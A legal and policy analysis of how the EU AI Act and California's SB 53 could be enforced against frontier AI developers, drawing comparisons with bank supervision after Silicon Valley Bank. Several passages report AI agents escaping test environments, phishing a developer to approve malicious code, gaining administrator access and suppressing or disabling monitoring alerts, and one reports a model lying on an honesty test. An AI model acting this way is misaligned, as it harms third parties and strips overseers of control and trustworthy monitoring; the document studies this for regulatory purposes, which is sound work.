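Regulators can learn what a company knew and did from its documents, but finding out what a model can do requires testing it. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model when information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance. The office can also test a model to investigate systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, even if it has not requested information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send a model inputs and receive its outputs, or by further means, including the source code.

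The implementing regulation, which has been in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, spells out how far this can go. Its Article 2 lists several kinds of access:

- ordinary or internal interfaces to the model
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction

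The Commission can request any access the provider's employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would need a reason to demand the model's weights.

An evaluator can learn different things at each level of access. Through an ordinary interface, an evaluator sees roughly what a customer sees, including the effects of any filters the company has placed around the model. Internal access can show how the model behaves without those filters, which is closer to the conditions of the July incidents. With the weights, an evaluator can study the model's internal workings, or train it further to find out whether it has abilities it does not normally display.

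Companies can obstruct a test without refusing it, since a slow connection or a cap on queries could make thousands of test runs impractical. To prevent this, the regulation lets the European Commission set minimum requirements for speed and volume, and forbids constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the tests might train the model to pass them, or prepare its defence before the office had reached a view. But logs are also how Anthropic discovered its own incidents, so evaluators will need to keep good records of their own when the developer's logging is off. Otherwise the developer could later dispute the results, and neither side could check them.

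### Who can test independently

The AI Office can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. Under Article 3 of the implementing regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider under investigation or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and stay independent throughout the appointment.

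The Commission weighs these factors, and a past contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. A stricter rule might have left very few candidates, since much of the experience in testing frontier models comes from working with the companies that build them. Irregular, for example, knows a great deal about cybersecurity evaluations, but it was Anthropic's partner in the tests that went wrong.

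A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the objection alone ends the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. It would therefore be hard for a provider to delay a case by challenging one expert after another. The Commission can also end an appointment itself if an expert's independence comes into serious doubt or the expert fails to protect confidential information.

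Under Article 4, the Commission can find people by publishing a call and keeping a standing list, using a public procurement procedure, or appointing members of the scientific panel directly. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the panel has 60 independent experts, and the office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose work includes model testing, as lead scientific adviser.

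The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September. It may not have enough people to use them often. Lawfare cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies report, including their use of computing power and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations.

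Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, give some idea of what outside evaluators can find. According to Wright, agents it tested between 25 and 28 July took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and sent phishing emails to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested with its cybersecurity filters switched off, took the other two.

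This is direct evidence of how the models behave, independent of either company's account. It is also a warning for Brussels, because the agents acted on the real internet during a government evaluation. The institute noticed the traffic leaving its network and contained the incident in about an hour. The AI Office would need at least that level of monitoring before running similar tests.

A test like this is weak evidence of whether the developer broke the law. It cannot show what risks the company had assessed before release, what its staff knew, or whether the company followed its own framework. The model may also have changed since the events under investigation. If the AI Office tested OpenAI's current models, it might learn whether they could break out again, but it would still need the company's records from May to July to judge how OpenAI handled the warnings it had.

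## Deciding whether the facts amount to a breach

Before finding a breach, the Commission in Europe, or usually a judge in the United States, has to answer six questions:

1. Does the law cover this company and this model?
2. Did the duty apply at the time?
3. What exactly did the duty require?
4. What did the company do, or fail to do?
5. Does the law require fault, and was the company at fault?
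6. Is the evidence strong enough?

A finding of breach usually depends on several points, and a company can usually avoid one by successfully disputing any of them. Even whether the law covers a particular model can be uncertain. SB 53 counts the computation used in fine-tuning as well as in original training, so two models built on the same base can fall on different sides of its computation threshold.

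Two disputes from 2026 involve different parts of the list. A watchdog's complaint about an OpenAI model released in February depends mainly on what the duty required. In the dispute over the July hacks, coverage, timing and fault are also in doubt.

### Fault

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a model provider only if it finds that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". This requirement applies to breaches of the AI Act's substantive duties and to incorrect answers, refused access and ignored requests for corrective measures. Roughly, a company acts intentionally if it knows what it is doing and negligently if it ought to have known.

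EU competition law uses the same phrase, and the Court of Justice has read it broadly. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was of the prohibited kind, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a 2023 judgment about a data protection fine, the court applied this test and added that the regulator need not show that management knew. If the court takes the same approach to the AI Act, a developer could not defend itself by showing that a warning never reached its executives.

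SB 53's penalty section covers a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or departs from its own framework. It does not mention intent or negligence. On a plain reading, a company that honestly misunderstands its own framework can still break the law, although the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

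The ban on false or misleading statements is the exception, because it exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in context. A sincere but careless claim would not qualify. Legislators added this exemption in the final amendments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It covers only statements, so a developer that misread its framework, departed from it and then announced that it had complied might have a defence for the announcement but not for the departure.

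### Proof

In an American civil case, the state normally has to prove its claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means that the claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the state loses. California's Evidence Code makes this standard the default, and SB 53 sets no other standard for penalties.

The AI Act does not define a standard of proof. In competition cases, EU courts expect the Commission to produce precise and consistent evidence, and they give the company the benefit of any remaining doubt. They would probably apply the same standard to cases under the AI Act.

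The burden of proof matters a great deal when nobody has a good test for the disputed fact. The lack of a good test is common with frontier models, and it was one of the problems in the February dispute.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds and the corresponding safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without safeguards the framework required at that level, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

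The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cyber capability, the safeguards column includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means acting against the developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the developer. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, the framework warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get around OpenAI's technical controls might leave the company unable to track its other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

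OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it had "recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that the model had such autonomy, so on this reading the safeguards were not required.

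The Midas Project's reading fits the words better. The safeguard has its own condition, large-scale internal deployment, which does not include autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

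OpenAI's reading has some support in the table's purpose. The column heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the risk these safeguards address is described only in combination with autonomy. The framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm.

If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, California would have a fairly strong case. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use worked after the fact and did not protect against harm as a proper safeguards report would require. The state would still have to show that the internal deployment was "large-scale", but OpenAI's description of a monitoring system covering all ordinary internal use of Codex would help. Good faith would be no defence, because the claim would concern conduct.

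Under OpenAI's reading, the state would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, and the evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, which its spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed. The model solved 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, and the company wrote that the results suggested improved autonomy over long tasks. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one of the test suites run by Irregular, the outside security firm. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

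The lack of a good test would probably help OpenAI in court, since the state has the burden of proof, but it is also the weakest part of the company's position. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability as High because it could not rule that level out, yet treated autonomy as absent because it had found no evidence of it.

California could also bring a claim about misleading statements. OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards", which could mislead a reader if OpenAI left some of them out. This claim looks weaker because OpenAI disclosed its interpretation later in the same document, and the good-faith exception would apply if that interpretation was reasonable.

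If the note in the system card changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days under SB 53 to publish the modified version with a justification. If the note only clarified the framework, the original wording still applied on the day of release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the wording before releasing the model.

It is also unclear which document California's SB 53 made binding. In February, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. A court would have to decide which promises SB 53 covered in February, before the newer document existed. The same dispute about a model released today would be harder to bring under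 SB 53.

OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the allegation has not led to a finding.

### The July incidents under the AI Act

A European case against OpenAI or Anthropic would naturally start with Article 55. The first obstacle is the Act's treatment of research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the hacks had raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

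The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. The unreleased model in OpenAI's tests seems to qualify on both grounds. But Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the tests also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was newly released when the news broke. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market when a test took place, the exemption would not cover that test. The Commission therefore needs the release and test dates for each model, including Anthropic's.

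The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial outside the laboratory meant to gather data about a system. Although the agents acted in the real world, their accidental escape fits this definition poorly because OpenAI and Anthropic had intended to keep the tests contained.

A Commission official has argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This argument seems open to challenge, because the Act's duties depend on "placing on the market", which means supplying a model commercially. An escaped model may do damage in Europe without anyone having supplied it to a customer.

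The Commission has a better argument in Article 55 itself, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything from the main training run onwards as part of the model's lifecycle. On this view, a company that sells a model must also have managed the risks of building it. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument is weaker for a model that never reaches the market, because the company may never become its "provider" under the Act.

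If Article 55 applies, the duty to assess and mitigate risks is the most promising basis for a finding. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and test runs in which models could use tools.

The other duties look less useful to the Commission. Both companies were evaluating their models, as the Act requires, and both informed the Commission before they informed the public. The Act's definition of a serious incident mainly covers serious harm to people, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, though a hack that exposed personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

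California alleges that some agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If the allegation proves true, the duty to keep a model and its infrastructure secure could matter more.

The Commission would then have to prove fault. The evidence of negligence against OpenAI is substantial, because in late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who sued the company on 16 November, called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the company will struggle to argue that it could not have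 foreseen the attack.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does not help much against a charge of negligence, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

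Anthropic's position is somewhat better because it believed its tests had no internet connection, and no earlier warning like OpenAI's has become public. But the Commission could still ask why nobody checked the connection before running tests of how well a model can hack.

### Fines for conduct before August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the fines in Article 101 began to apply only a year later. The known hacks by both companies' models took place between April and July 2026, after the duties took effect but before the fines did.

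Article 101 does not specify whether the Commission can fine earlier conduct. The Commission could argue that the companies were already bound by the duties and had known since the Act's publication in 2024 that fines were coming. But knowing this does not mean they were already liable to fines. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars a heavier criminal penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed, and EU courts have applied the same principle to competition fines. A fine based only on events from April to July would therefore be vulnerable on appeal.

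The Act provides no stand-alone non-compliance decision against a model provider, so if the Commission cannot fine the conduct, it probably cannot make a formal finding about it either.

The Commission could best avoid this problem by showing that a failure continued after 2 August. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had defined and started to implement stronger security requirements in the weeks after the incident, which suggests that some gaps remained in early August. It also said it had paused the riskiest work immediately, so the remaining breach might be short and minor. The earlier events could still be evidence that the company knew about the danger.

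The companies' answers to the Commission's autumn requests do not raise the same difficulty, because a misleading answer sent in November would be a new breach. The Commission could fine a company for that answer even if it could not fine the company over the hacks themselves.

### The July incidents under SB 53

The duties and penalties in California's SB 53 took effect together in January 2026, so it doesn't have the same timing problem. The difficulty is its definition of a critical safety incident. Under the law, an unsupervised cyberattack is one kind of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, so the type of event matches, but the known harm is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

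The drafting history makes it difficult to argue that smaller harm should also count if it came from the same kind of danger. A California Senate press release about an earlier version of the bill gave major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of incidents that companies would have to report. The final amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. A court would probably conclude that legislators had chosen a narrower duty, even though the bill's author now regards the gap as a mistake.

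California's best argument that OpenAI breached its reporting duty rests on the category for models that deceive their own developer. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but the exclusion might not apply because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. The state would still have to show deception, and a model that breaks out through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone.

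A later disclosure may fit the category better. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Hiding activity from a monitor is much closer to deception. The state would still need to establish when OpenAI discovered the conduct and show that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

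California could instead try to show that OpenAI departed from its own framework, which by July was probably the Frontier Governance Framework. It describes a process for potential safety incidents to be "triaged, investigated, escalated, and remediated as appropriate". Staff handling the security response on 5 July did not recognise how serious the agents' conduct was, and testing resumed. That looks like a failure to escalate, but the words "as appropriate" let OpenAI argue that staff followed the process and made an honest error of judgement. The framework also covers internal use only "in some cases", though it mentions models getting around oversight.

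According to press accounts, Bonta's suit uses older laws to allege a public nuisance and "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. For these claims, the state does not have to show a critical safety incident or the breach of a particular promise in a safety framework. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta accused OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. Knowledge would strengthen the case, but to prove a fraudulent business practice under California law, the state generally has to show only that the practice was likely to deceive the public, not that the company intended to.

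### What signing the Code of Practice changes

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's Code of Practice, which affects how the Commission would judge them. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until official European standards are available. A company that follows one of those standards will be legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The Code does not create that presumption, so the Commission could in principle find that a company broke the Act despite following the Code, though it would have trouble calling such a company negligent.

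A signatory that departs from the Code is in a weaker position because the Commission can use the company's own commitments as a measure of what a careful provider would do. The Commission still has to prove a breach of the Act. Signatories to the safety chapter agree to manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release. OpenAI and Anthropic can still argue that the research exemption covers their tests, since a voluntary commitment cannot widen the law's scope, but the argument is awkward because they had agreed to assess those risks anyway.

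The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, though Article 101 does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A company that made a serious effort to follow the Code could expect a lower fine, but one that signed and then ignored it might not.

Companies that have not signed the Code must show that they comply by "alternative adequate means". Meta, which did not sign, has to do this for its models, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, has to do it for documentation and copyright. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their own measures with the Code and explain the gaps, which makes the Code a practical benchmark for them too. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and access.

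Signing the Code also gives the AI Office more to check. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the Code. The AI Office receives the full version, which may contain more specific promises than outside watchdogs can read.

### Do self-written frameworks reward vagueness?

California's legislators largely let companies decide what to promise in their safety plans. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans. Critics argue that this rewards companies for promising little.

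In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues on behalf of the Midas Project that Anthropic had a detailed policy tying specific capabilities to specific safeguards, but published a separate, thinner document to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, that document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it is so easy to follow.

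If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its Frontier Governance Framework defines the highest cyber tier in almost the same words but does not require a halt. Development can continue if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI also describes its approach to harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control, as "exploratory".

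This is good evidence that companies write more cautiously when a promise becomes enforceable, but it comes from only two companies, and they may have had other reasons. OpenAI, for example, says its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. Either way, a regulator in California may now have less to enforce than a reader of the older documents would expect.

Even the older, stronger promises can be hard to apply. After the July hack, several experts told Nolan that OpenAI's models seemed to have reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed but saw room for dispute, because one version of the test requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Under the framework, a model can also reach Critical by devising a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal. That version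 omits the phrase about severity, but people can still argue about what counts as new or well defended. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models had met the threshold.

Departures from a precise commitment are easier to identify. In August 2025, xAI committed in a published framework not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a specific honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, but under it, a rival with no numerical limit would have faced less legal risk for releasing the same model.

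A precise threshold can also shift the pressure from how a company interprets the rule to how it measures its systems. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but a regulator enforcing a strict threshold would still need to check the company's tests as well as its conclusion.

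Dean Ball, whose reply Gallagher also reports, sees SB 53's lack of detailed rules as arguably a strength because he thinks the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. OpenAI's experience gives his argument some support. In its April 2025 framework, the company treated autonomy as important before it had a robust way to measure it, and by August 2026 it was saying it needed an approach that went beyond that framework. A legislature would probably have updated such rules more slowly.

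Ball's argument is strongest against detailed technical rules written into a statute, but it does not show that each company should write its own rules. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where an expert body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. No equivalent body exists for frontier AI, and creating one would take time.

Another option is a general standard of reasonableness. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, praised that version, but New York later rewrote the act along California's lines. A reasonableness standard can keep up with the technology because a court can compare a company with current good practice,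 and a company could not weaken it by rewriting its own safety protocol. But the standard is vague, so developers would find it harder to know in advance whether they complied.

Under existing law, judges could still make vague safety frameworks less advantageous to developers. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, and they could treat safety frameworks the same way, though no court has yet had to decide whether to do so. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, which might encourage this approach, but that requirement applies to the statute rather than to a company's document. A developer would argue that it should not pay a penalty for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear.

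## Choosing between informal correction and a formal finding

A regulator that can prove a breach can still choose whether, when and how formally to act on it. Lawyers call this "enforcement discretion", and the frontier AI laws give regulators a lot of it. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" fine a provider, and the state laws allow but do not require an attorney general to sue.

No frontier AI law has yet produced a finding, so the best evidence on how regulators use this freedom comes from bank supervision. American bank examiners handle most problems through confidential findings. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published much of its file on the bank. The file shows that examiners had found serious problems well over a year before the failure, and that their first enforcement document was still a draft when the bank closed.

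### The options

A regulator can reasonably do nothing when the evidence is weak, the breach is trivial, or its staff have a more serious case to handle. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants stronger enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office's few enforcement staff should concentrate on the small number of providers with the most capable models. But when a regulator does nothing, other companies don't learn what the law requires. For example, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has produced no official answer, so a developer with similar wording in its own framework still can't tell whether it can safely adopt OpenAI's reading.

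Private advice is faster than any formal step, and companies tend to share more when they are not preparing a legal defence. It also keeps sensitive details secret, which matters if the problem is an exploitable flaw in a model's safeguards. But private advice sets no precedent, and outsiders cannot judge whether the regulator was firm or lenient. A company that doubts the regulator will ever go further can use the talks to stall.

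If the regulator wants a specific change, it can ask the developer for commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This spares the developer a fine and the regulator a long case that it might lose. But the legal question stays open, because a developer can promise to monitor its test environments without conceding that the AI Act covers them.

Opening proceedings shows that the regulator takes its suspicion seriously, though it has not yet concluded anything. The company will probably become more guarded, and its reputation may suffer before anyone has proved a breach.

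A public finding has the widest effect because every developer can learn from it what a duty means. It is also the slowest option and the most open to appeal. The European Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and took two years to issue a decision and a fine. A regulator that loses an early case may also weaken the law it is trying to enforce. The choice is even harder under the AI Act, where a finding against a model provider has to be made through the procedure for fines.

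### How bank examiners escalate

Bank examiners have more steps to choose from. They visit a bank, review its records, rate its condition and tell its managers what to fix. They record the more important problems as "matters requiring attention". The Federal Reserve also uses "matters requiring immediate attention" for more urgent ones.

If a bank does not fix the problems, examiners can move to an informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank commits to specific changes. Formal actions are more severe and include orders to stop a practice, the removal of senior managers and the end of the bank's deposit insurance.

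Many matters requiring attention concern practices that examiners consider poor but that no rule forbids. The Federal Reserve confirmed in a 2021 rule that its supervisory guidance does not have the force of law. Banks may still feel they have to comply, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that these findings are often mandates in practice.

Bank examiners have a special reason to keep their findings secret, because news that they distrust a bank could start a run on it. AI developers have no depositors, so this reason does not apply to them. The case for secrecy in AI rests on security and trade secrets, which would more often justify redacting a finding than withholding it entirely.

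### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities. These lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, while customers were withdrawing deposits. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next morning. California's banking regulator closed it on 10 March.

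The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review. Twelve of them called for immediate attention, and the oldest dated from June 2019. The main events were:

- **November 2021:** Examiners issue six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. They consider downgrading its governance rating but decide that they lack enough support.
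- **May 2022:** They issue three findings for immediate attention, on the board, risk management and internal audit.
- **July and August 2022:** They present lower ratings to the board on 21 July and confirm them by letter on 17 August. This is the first downgrade since at least 2017.
- **November 2022:** They issue the first finding on interest rate risk.
- **December 2022:** They warn senior colleagues that clients have withdrawn $49 billion during the year.
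- **March 2023:** The bank fails. The memorandum of understanding is still a draft after more than seven months of work.

Under the Federal Reserve's rules, the "Deficient-1" governance rating that the bank received in August created a presumption that supervisors would take an informal enforcement action. But the draft of that action had to pass through the San Francisco Fed, two groups of staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the California regulator. The Federal Reserve also found that officials delayed the draft while they considered whether upcoming examinations might add to it.

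Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure for several years to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required either, but the pressure affected what they did. In 2021, staff told the bank to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

An earlier favourable rating also made it harder to downgrade the bank. A new team took over in 2021, when the bank became large enough for stricter supervision, and soon found fundamental weaknesses. The previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, so the new team's colleagues doubted that a downgrade would look reasonable. The weaknesses predated that rating, but contradicting it seemed to need more evidence than confirming it would have.

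The most striking lapse involved a breach of the law. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed liquidity stress tests that a federal regulation required it to run on itself. Supervisors, like the bank, described the shortfall as "operational". The review concluded that the shortfall violated the regulation and that supervisors should have demanded immediate action.

Part of the problem was that supervisors focused on the wrong issues. Judging by their titles in the Federal Reserve's list, 13 of the 31 open findings concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity, and only one concerned interest rate risk. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed deficiencies in how the bank handled that risk, but until November 2022 they raised them only in written advisories or in conversation. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors needed to direct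 their considerable existing powers at the core financial risks, rather than simply be tougher.

Private findings did not reliably lead to repairs either. Examiners criticised the bank's emergency funding plan in November 2021, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that the bank had only partly fixed it 16 months later. Outsiders could not see any of this at the time. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explains that the Board normally keeps such material confidential and released it because the events were exceptional. Board staff also missed the problem, and in 2022 rated the San Francisco Fed's oversight of large banks "Strong".

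It is less clear that faster escalation would have saved the bank. Interest rates had risen sharply by August 2022, and a memorandum signed that autumn would have dealt mainly with governance and risk management. A firm demand in 2020 or 2021 to reduce the interest rate risk would have had a better chance. The review warns that its staff wrote with hindsight, in under seven weeks, and that the causes of a single failure are difficult to separate. The Federal Reserve's inspector general noted that supervisors waited until August 2022 to downgrade the bank, although they had already identified its weaknesses (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

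### The same rules in different hands

Silicon Valley Bank is only one case, and people studied it because it failed. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides broader evidence that an examination's outcome depends on who conducts it.

Comparing regulators is usually difficult because banks can choose a charter partly for the regulator that comes with it, so a lenient regulator might attract different banks than a strict one. The study avoids this problem by using a rotation that followed a 1994 law. State and federal examiners took turns examining the same state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. The schedule did not depend on a bank's health, so neither type of examiner should have systematically examined banks when they were in worse condition.

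Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave banks from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate six components, such as capital, management and liquidity, from 1 (best) to 5. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. The gap appeared in all six components but was largest for management, which probably leaves the most room for judgement.

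Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns under federal examiners. Some seem to have tidied their accounts before a federal visit, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the difference in ratings.

The gap between the two types of examiner widened when the local economy was weak, and local unemployment explained more of the state examiners' leniency than any other factor tested. Shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered. The evidence did not support corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them.

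States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and the banks that failed there were more expensive to resolve. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because the rotation did not randomly assign lenient examiners to states. The 2013 draft of the study stated that inconsistency "adversely impacts" the effectiveness of regulation, while the published version says only that it "may" do so. The rotation also covered mostly small banks in good condition. State member banks of the Federal Reserve, the larger of the two groups, had average assets of about $160 million at the start, compared with Silicon Valley Bank's $212 billion.

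The finding matters for AI because different offices in California, New York and Illinois will apply nearly identical duties. The study suggests that they will differ most on questions of judgement, such as whether a company handled an incident "as appropriate", and that a state which depends heavily on an industry may be more lenient with it in bad times. California is an obvious candidate for such leniency, although so far it is the state that has sued OpenAI.

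### Fixed triggers

One remedy for slow or uneven judgement is to give regulators less discretion. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators let insolvent institutions stay open while their losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a rule that requires regulators to take set measures when a bank's capital (the owners' money that absorbs its losses) falls below certain levels.

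The table gives two of the ratios that have applied since 2015. Risk-weighted assets give less weight to safer assets, and the leverage ratio compares the bank's core capital with its total assets. A bank that misses any one of a category's thresholds is placed in a lower category.

| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio, % | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 5 or more | None |
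| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | Limits on taking deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 | Below 4 | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 | Below 3 | The regulator must take stronger steps, such as requiring the bank to raise capital or merge |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | (same test) | The regulator must generally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

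The rule makes delay harder to defend, because a regulator that wants to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open has to justify the decision in writing. Banks also know the consequences in advance, which gives them a reason to raise capital before they reach a threshold.

The rule's weakness is that capital falls late. A bank reports a loss only after a loan has gone bad or it has sold an asset for less than it paid, and by then the decisions that caused the loss may be years old. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the rule's performance in the financial crisis. It found that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, those losses were similar to losses at failed banks that had never gone through the process. The office recommended that regulators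 consider adding other warning signs to the triggers.

The inspectors general of the banking agencies also examined the rule that year. They found that regulators had generally applied it properly and closed the weakest banks promptly, but the losses were still large. Examiners had often identified the underlying problems before a bank's capital fell.

A fixed trigger can fail when the measure behind it is incomplete, and Silicon Valley Bank is an extreme example. Its capital ratios stayed comfortably above the thresholds, and supervisors gave its capital the highest available grade in August 2022 and again in October. But the rules at the time let a bank of its size leave certain unrealised losses on securities out of its regulatory capital, including some of the losses that mattered most. Under the rules in force before 2019, its reported capital would have been $1.9 billion lower in December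 2022.

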